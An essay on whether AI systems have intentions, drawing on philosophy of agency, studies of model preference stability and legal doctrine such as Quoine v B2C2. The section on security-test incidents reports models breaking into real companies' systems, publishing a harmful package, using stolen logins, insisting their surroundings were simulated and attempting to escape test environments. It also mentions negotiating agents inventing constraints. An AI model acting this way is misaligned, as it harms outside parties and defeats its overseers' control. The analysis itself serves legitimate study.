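Some philosophers argue that AI systems can be real agents whatever their origin. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, holds that a system has free will if it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, if it has alternatives to choose from, and if those states control what it does. List illustrates control with raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He would not have raised it without the intention to vote "yes", and with that intention he would still have raised it in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of his neurons is too fine-grained to explain the action in this way.

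List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we need to assume that it does to explain its behaviour. Physicists believe in gravity because they need it to explain what they observe, and he thinks we can have the same kind of reason to believe that an AI system is an agent. Dennett sometimes treated this explanatory success as what makes something an agent, but List treats it only as evidence, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but doesn't give them the ability.

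Critics object that an AI system is only running an algorithm. List answers that a human being is also a collection of cells, and that one description doesn't make the other false. Critics also point out that a language model may give different users inconsistent answers, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. List cites the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that an accurate internal picture of the world could help a system predict text. If so, training might produce such a picture even though the developers asked only for good predictions.

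List also rejects the idea that free agents must control everything that shaped their characters, since nobody could. If he is right, a model's goals can be its own even though training produced them. This is persuasive, but he still has to show that talk of goals is necessary and not just convenient. "Its developers trained it to be helpful" also briefly explains much of what a model does. But it doesn't explain why a model repairing a program opened one file before another, whereas "it was looking for the missing function" does. The argument from explanation is therefore stronger for a model's particular plans than for its general character.

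Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, make a similar case for what they call language agents, in which a program links a language model to files of observations, plans and goals and repeatedly prompts it for the next action. Their main example is from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. One resident's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent went round the town inviting everyone and asking what they would like to do at the party, and it used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal of a party, little connects all these conversations.

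They consider two forms of interpretationism, the view that having beliefs and desires depends on being suitably interpretable as having them. They take the distinction from the philosopher William Child. On the pure form, being interpretable in this way is enough, so even a thermometer might have beliefs. The supplemented form also requires a further condition. One such condition, which they attribute to Dennett, is that ascribing beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact would.

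The further condition is a fair test of the designer-intent reading. A simple thermostat fails it, because "It is a device for keeping the room warm" explains what the thermostat does as well as any belief could. The party planner passes in part. Its goal of holding a party is explained by design, since somebody typed that goal into its description, but nobody typed in its conversations. To explain why it asked one neighbour about music, we have to mention its plan, much as we had to mention the rover's route to explain why its wheels turned.

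### Proxies and tools

In a footnote to *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess (2026) wrote that for elementary machines, intent is "simply a proxy for some human's intent". This is the designer-intent reading, but he added that it "quickly becomes cumbersome". A door handle still opens and closes a door long after its inventor has gone. Burgess prefers to describe people and machines in the same terms, and defines intent as the selection, from several courses of action, of one whose outcome satisfies certain constraints. This definition is broad enough to include an automatic gearbox, which selects gears in roughly this way.

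Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more cautious. They use "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence, while its objectives and limits "remain grounded in human design and use". They also warn against treating behaviour that looks intentional as evidence of intentionality. In a classic experiment, people who watched triangles and circles move on a screen described pursuit, fear and escape. Users of the early chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding because of superficial cues in its replies. A language model gives much stronger cues, and Freire and colleagues suggest that better performance may simply strengthen the illusion.

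The philosopher Grindrod has used Millikan's theory to argue that a language model's words really are about things, because the model exploits a mapping between its internal states and the world. Freire and colleagues reply in their review that even if this is right, it doesn't follow that the model does so intentionally.

The warning is sound about how much we can infer from appearances, but it leaves open what better evidence would show. Calling language models agentic tools does not settle the matter either, because the definition requires their objectives to come from people. A model that took up an objective nobody had given it would no longer fit the definition.

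### Goals without minds

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to investigate a model's goals without first deciding whether it has a mind. Philosophers call belief, desire and intention "propositional attitudes" because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as "it will rain". People usually take beliefs and desires to be mental states, so ascribing them to a machine is controversial. Chalmers therefore introduces a broader class of "generalized" attitudes, which includes the goals and models of the world that engineers already ascribe to their systems. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70 without having a mind.

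He thinks researchers should identify a model's attitudes as well as the concepts active inside it. A system may represent banks often refusing loans to members of some group, and it matters greatly whether the system believes this happens or is trying to bring it about. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes, based on its internal workings as well as its behaviour. This record would supply some of what Shah found missing from the intentional stance, since it might reveal a goal before the model acted on it in an unfamiliar situation.

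The class of goals Chalmers proposes includes the thermostat's, so we can't use it to decide whether a goal is the machine's own. We can agree that a model has a certain goal in this sense and still disagree about whether that goal is really its developers'.

### Do the preferences stay put?

Burgess compares changing a machine's assigned purpose to taking a new job. The comparison suits language models, since the same model can tutor a child and then fix software. But a person who changes jobs keeps many other aims, and researchers have tried to find out whether a model does too.

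Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models repeated choices between two outcomes, drawn from a list of 500. One outcome was "You receive a pet parrot" and another was that AIs gain the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers also swapped the order of the options. They then looked for a single scale of value that would account for the choices. Each outcome x has an average value μ_x on the scale and a variance σ_x², which allows for inconsistent answers, and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

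P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x averages one point more than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

A scale like this fits preferences badly if they form a circle, as when a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano, and a piano to a parrot. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form such a circle. In the largest models the figure was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense", and that developers' existing controls had not prevented some disturbing ones. Some models, for example, valued AIs above people.

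A later paper, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), repeated the procedure with seven newer models and outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted scales had an average accuracy of 94% in predicting choices that the researchers had held back. So the models do choose consistently, at least when researchers ask in this way.

There is also some evidence that models give similar answers when a prompt is reworded. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to 92 policy questions with and without an instruction to pretend to be an American voter. Agreement averaged about 0.7, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which studied how models trade people's inconvenience against money, found that minor changes to the prompt substantially changed the models' decisions. Changing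 the language from English had by far the largest effect, even on a Llama model that was otherwise stable.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead of the wording. They had five models make the same choices with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had the better "vibes" and which had the higher life expectancy. The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and the model's choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least, with 15.

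In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*. The broad order of the categories stayed the same in every context, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model writing a news article treated 10 lives in one region as worth 10 in another, a change of this size would mean that it treated them as worth about 25 when writing something else. The choices that changed most included those about harm, fairness between groups and the model's own preservation. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of stances that depend on context rather than a single fixed system of values.

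This may be too strong. A journalist writing a video script for somebody else would also make different choices than she does in her news articles, and we wouldn't infer that her values had changed. The models may have been choosing what suited the piece of writing. But then the answers that Mazeika and colleagues collected may also have been chosen to suit a questionnaire. The results support ascribing some rough, lasting priorities to these models but not exact values.

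Even stable preferences wouldn't be intentions, since someone can prefer Paris to Rome for years without planning to visit either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models' preferences affected their behaviour, and its subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap". Evidence of commitment has to come from what a model does over a long task, especially when something gets in the way.

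### Four exercises that reached real companies

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a machine in a fictional setting and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a mistake in the setup.

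*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whoever has an intent from whoever carries it out. It also describes requests that leave something unsaid even though the person has a specific answer in mind. Both ideas help separate what Anthropic wanted from what the task instructions said and what the models did. Anthropic wanted to measure its models' skills without harming anyone outside the test. The instructions were to find the hidden text, with no limits on where to look. The models looked on the real internet, carrying out the instructions in a way Anthropic would have forbidden if it had thought of it.

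Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. An experimental model at first concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a company's database. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

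Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It found no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own" and said that the models had acted on a false belief. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and thought it had been too quick to say what the models believed. It described the models' reasoning as biased towards continuing and their conduct as reckless, but still found no goals beyond the assigned task.

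The change of mind about Mythos 5 came partly from experiments. When researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps. The researchers also restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The model then said the internet might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it was just as likely to go ahead. It always abandoned that route only when a message stated outright that the system was real, and in 22% of those cases it still looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

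### Intention, malfunction or necessity?

Going against a maker's wishes doesn't by itself show an intention, since a thermostat with a stuck switch does that too. But Mythos 5 had no such fault. When one way of getting an account on the repository failed, it tried others, and it kept working towards publication for more than a thousand steps. This looks like a plan in Bratman's sense, since the model decided to publish and then worked through the problems that decision raised.

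A simpler explanation is that language models continue texts, and after a long record of attempts to publish a package, the most likely continuation may just be another attempt. Anthropic found some evidence of such momentum. A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since. Still, momentum alone doesn't explain why the methods changed while the aim stayed the same, or why a model that had just learned a system was real would look for a simulated one instead. It seems fair to say that the model intended to publish the package, at least in the thin sense in which the rover intended to pass the boulder on the left. Baker's 1981 view would still rule this out unless the model could think of itself as "I".

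The model's final goal, however, was the one in its instructions. The robot that changed sides gave up its sleeper for another capsule, whereas Mythos 5 was still looking for the hidden text when its session ended. It departed from its developers' wishes in how it pursued that goal. We can call this a malfunction, meaning that the model didn't behave as its developers wanted, and still say that it intended what it did, just as an employee can breach company policy on purpose.

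Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, offers an explanation that uses neither idea. Instrumental goals are goals that a system pursues because they help with something else, such as acquiring resources in order to finish a job. Fourie treats AI systems as artifacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and use. Nothing in silicon or in an algorithm aims at these ends, just as nothing in wood aims at becoming a bed. But an end can make other things necessary, as building a house requires bricks and beams. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. An AI system with a demanding goal and limited resources may likewise need to acquire more, though nobody told it to. Fourie argues that we should expect this of complex artifacts and that it is "not a malfunction".

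Other unplanned behaviour happens by accident. In an example from Aristotle, a man goes to the market to buy vegetables and meets someone who owes him money. Each has his own reason for being there, but neither planned the meeting.

Both ideas fit the incidents quite well. By accident, a fictional company had the same name as a real one and the internet connection was open. Once Mythos 5 had chosen its plan, it needed an account on the repository, though nobody had asked it to get one. Fourie's view has the advantage of explaining this without supposing that the model secretly wished to cause harm.

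It works less well as an alternative to intention. People also adopt means because their ends require them. A woman who has decided to catch the nine o'clock train has to go to the station, and she still intends to go there. To show that the model didn't intend its means, Fourie would need to show that it never represented them as means to its goal. The record of its reasoning suggests that it did represent them this way, although Anthropic's researchers found weak signs that what the model wrote didn't always match its internal state. The researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

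The harmful plan wasn't strictly necessary either, since the model could have given up. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with a similar problem and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of its runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. All three had the same goal and surroundings, so the difference must lie in the models. Training can make a large difference to particular instrumental goals, though Fourie may be right that developers can generally only manage such goals, not eliminate them like bugs. In another simulation, Mythos 5 tried to get out of the test environment in 59% of its runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

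Training may also explain why Mythos 5 was so ready to believe it was in a simulation. Many of its training tasks took place in simulations, so that belief was usually right. If it carried the habit onto the real internet, its mistake was like the apple tree's when somebody lit a fire beneath it. But during training, reckless behaviour that the model excused in this way fell from 0.65% to 0.14% of episodes in the relevant tasks, so training wasn't simply teaching it the excuse. Anthropic found no single root cause.

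It did find a decision that probably made things worse. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on some impossible tasks, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The second was trained without those tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company chose it because it expected users to prefer it too. That version had done slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than those seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic now considers removing the impossible tasks a mistake. Nobody wanted a reckless model, but the version employees preferred for its ease of use was probably more reckless than it needed to be.

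## Whose intent the law finds when a machine acts

If the company whose database Claude Mythos 5 entered had sued, the judge could not have waited for philosophers to agree on whether the model intended to get in. The legal scholars Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that judges don't need that agreement. In their view, legal intent is a tool for deciding who must answer for an act, and it has three functions.

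In contract law, intent determines whether an act has legal effect. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Zehmer said he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had given the buyer good reason to take him seriously.

In criminal law, intent determines how much blame someone deserves. Juries rarely have direct evidence of it, so they infer it from what the defendant did. American courts convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or by combining what several employees knew.

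In the law of civil wrongs, intent is used to identify conduct that creates a serious risk. Someone who pulls a chair from under a person about to sit down may only want the chair, but in law still intends the fall if substantially certain that it will happen.

Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality makes little legal difference. Gervais and Nay point out that a company's intent is openly derived, and courts accept it anyway.

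Their argument is strongest for contracts. It is weaker for crimes, because inferring intent from conduct doesn't show that intent is only a legal tool, just as inferring fire from smoke doesn't show that the fire isn't real. The company examples also depend on employees, who have minds. Gervais and Nay accept that punishment normally requires a guilty mind, and they refuse to ascribe one to a machine.

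### A sale at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned an exchange for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether, run by Quoine. Quoine also placed most of the orders that kept the market active, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. The dispute began in April 2017, when Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to this program, which stopped placing orders. Over the next six days the exchange gradually ran short of orders.

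The trading firm B2C2 used software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost single-handedly. It normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders, Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. One night the exchange's software classed two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans. It then bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

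Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake, but did not, and behaved unconscionably. The judges therefore had to identify a relevant state of mind, even though two programs had made the trades with no person watching.

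Four of the five judges looked to the programmer. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit this. They also took account of anything he learned before the trades, so a programmer who discovered a fault couldn't keep quiet and let the software run. Boonen had thought a sale at that price unlikely and had chosen it mainly to protect his firm if something unexpected happened, so the trades stood. The majority also thought the buyers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

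Testing what the operator knew at the moment of the sale would have led to the same result, but for the bad reason that nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were taking place. Firms that trade by algorithm never know this at the time, so the test would protect all of them from claims of mistake, as two commentators quoted in the judgment pointed out.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2 sent Quoine an email about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" at 6.15 the next morning. Mance thought this confirmed that any reasonable trader would have recognised an error at once, and he would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority found his approach artificial, because both sides had chosen to trade without a chance to review the terms.

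Quoine had also suggested at trial that the court treat the programs as legal agents. The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) compared them to a kitchen blender and found that they had "no mind of their own". If the court had ascribed a state of mind to B2C2's program, we might say that the program intended to sell ether for 10 bitcoin, since it offered to do so. But the program couldn't represent a buyer's mistake, so it can't have known about one.

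| Whose state of mind | What it included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer's, up to the time of the trades | No plan to exploit a mistake | Trades stand |
| The operator's, during the trades | No knowledge of the trades | Trades stand |
| A reasonable trader's, knowing the circumstances | Recognition of an obvious error | Quoine can reverse the trades |
| The program's | A shortage of orders, but nothing about a mistake | Trades stand |

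The last result might have been different with a more capable program, one that checked other exchanges, recorded that the buyer must be making an error, and then sold. If a court had treated that record as B2C2's own knowledge, Quoine would have had a much better case.

Boonen was both the programmer and a director of the firm that ran the program. So the majority and Mance disagreed more about whether to consider what he actually knew or what anyone would have concluded from the facts than about whose mind mattered. Mance's approach is closer to that of Gervais and Nay, who write that contract law "has never treated intent as an inner mental state". The majority, however, devoted much of its judgment to what Boonen had in mind.

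### When nobody wrote the rule

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* explains that the test suits these programs because every step they take goes back to a decision by the programmer. Systems that learn from data may give different outputs for the same input. The trial judge left open how the law should treat an AI that might have a mind of its own.

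Determinism seems the wrong test for when to look to the programmer's intent. A language model with no random element always gives the same answer to the same prompt, although nobody chose that answer. A program that sets prices by rolling an electronic die isn't deterministic, but its programmer wrote every rule it follows. The Court of Appeal also said that B2C2's software could not develop its own responses to changing conditions, and that description is more useful.

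For systems that can, Gervais and Nay would hold whoever put the system to work responsible. A company that tells an AI agent to negotiate the best available terms takes the risk of how the agent does so, as it would with an employee. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, their agents made up budget limits and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions. Employers are generally liable for false statements that employees make within the scope of their authority, and Gervais and Nay would apply the same rule here. English courts may find this harder because, as Young (2026) points out in *When chatbots mislead*, the traditional rules on misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency.

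Greater independence can also make a developer more likely to be liable for what a system does but less likely to have intended any particular act. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of English legal experts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce concluded that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes while working on its own. The taskforce's draft started from the premise that an AI system is not a legal person and so can't be liable itself.

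### Scoring intention from 0 to 4

If independence affects who is responsible, courts and regulators need a way to measure it. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose the Functional Intentionality Test. They use "intentionality" to mean a pattern of behaviour like the patterns from which courts infer intent, and they make no claim about consciousness. Evaluators would give a system tasks, interrupt or mislead it, and score its behaviour from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions.

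| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only reacts, with no goal | Keeps robust goals in many contexts |
| Foresight | Anticipates nothing | Reliably compares several possible futures |
| Volition | Acts only when prompted | Keeps directing its own actions in many contexts |
| Temporal commitment | Abandons a task immediately | Continues despite deliberate disruption |
| Coherence | Contradicts itself | Reasons consistently in many contexts |

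For temporal commitment, the intermediate scores are 1 if a system persists for two or three steps, 2 if it reliably completes tasks of medium length, and 3 if it keeps to a long-term plan despite mild disturbances. This dimension comes closest to Bratman's idea of an intention as a settled plan.

The overall score is the average of the five:

Score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

An average below 1 puts the system at level 0. Level 1 starts at 1, level 2 at 2, level 3 at 3 and level 4 at 3.6. Higher levels call for closer supervision, such as requiring a person to approve important actions.

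Chiappetta and Mahari have not run the test on a real system. Their only example is an imaginary assistant that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer, which they score at about 3.0, or level 3. If an evaluator marked it one point lower on a single dimension, the average would fall to 2.8 and the assistant would drop to level 2. They acknowledge that the thresholds are provisional, that nobody has shown that different evaluators would agree, and that a system might behave differently under evaluation.

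Averaging can also hide important differences. A system that scores 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else averages 3.2, as does one that scores 4 on foresight and 3 on everything else. The first is surely more worrying, because it would pursue its goals relentlessly without foreseeing the consequences. Chiappetta and Mahari partly address this by recommending limits tied to particular dimensions, such as restricting long tasks and unprompted tool use in a system that is persistent but has little foresight.

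### Does a high score excuse the designer?

Chiappetta and Mahari call intentionality in their sense a design choice. Developers can shorten a system's memory to make it less persistent, limit how far ahead it plans, or prevent it from acting unprompted. So a developer can't excuse a harmful act just by saying the system acted independently, because the developer chose to make it independent. The higher a system's score, the more its developer and deployer should supervise it.

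This is reasonable, but it makes designers responsible for how well a system can pursue goals, and not necessarily for each goal it adopts. The sleeper in Dennett's story chose to build a robot that could make plans, but did not choose to divert a river. Developers also control the results of training less precisely than they control a system's memory or tools. Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5, but could not directly set how reckless the model would be.

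The test also doesn't settle who should pay. Chiappetta and Mahari warn that when a system causes harm through a chain of actions nobody foresaw, the developer may lack the state of mind the law requires and the user may be too far removed from the decision. The system can't bear legal duties either, so responsibility "dissipates", they write.

Ascribing intent to the system might make this worse. A company could tell a court that its model had decided to deceive a customer and that no employee had intended this. Gervais and Nay answer that the excuse works better when courts treat the system's behaviour as legally irrelevant, because everyone involved can then blame its autonomy. They would treat the behaviour as intentional so that courts can attribute it to the people or companies behind it.

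They also respond to the objection that this effectively makes the system a legal person. They argue that a finding of intent for one purpose, such as a claim for damages, doesn't carry over to criminal guilt or the capacity to make contracts. The system also gains no rights, such as a right to own property or to sue, and responsibility stays with a human or a company. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court treated the recommendations of TikTok's algorithm as the company's own expressive conduct.

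The rule that a company must answer for what its system does keeps people from escaping responsibility by blaming the system. A court could apply that rule without ascribing any intent to the system, though ascribing intent may still help to show that a deceptive offer was not a random fault.

The rule helps less in criminal law, where a conviction usually depends on somebody's state of mind. Gervais and Nay suggest asking whether the people who released a system consciously ignored a serious and unjustifiable risk. Deliberately avoiding tests that would have revealed the risk could also count against them. Someone who honestly failed to see the risk might escape conviction for recklessness but could still have to pay damages.

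### What a court can leave undecided

Gervais and Nay list five considerations for deciding whether to treat a system's behaviour as intentional. Philosophers also discuss two of them, the system's independence and its persistence in pursuing a goal. The other three are whether its design encourages people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and where people use it. For example, they would set a lower threshold for a system that deals with children. The same chatbot, giving the same answers, could therefore count as acting intentionally in a school but not in an office. Moving a chatbot into a school doesn't change its goal, though the lower threshold may be a sensible way to protect children.

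Gervais and Nay's view also differs from interpretationism, on which a model may have a goal if ascribing one explains its behaviour well. They ask whether ascribing the goal would help a court allocate responsibility. A court could have good reason to ascribe it even if a simpler explanation fitted the behaviour better.

Making the designer or operator pay for what a machine does does not support the view that the intention behind it was the designer's. When a salesman lies to win a contract, his employer may have to compensate the customer, even though the intention to deceive was the salesman's.
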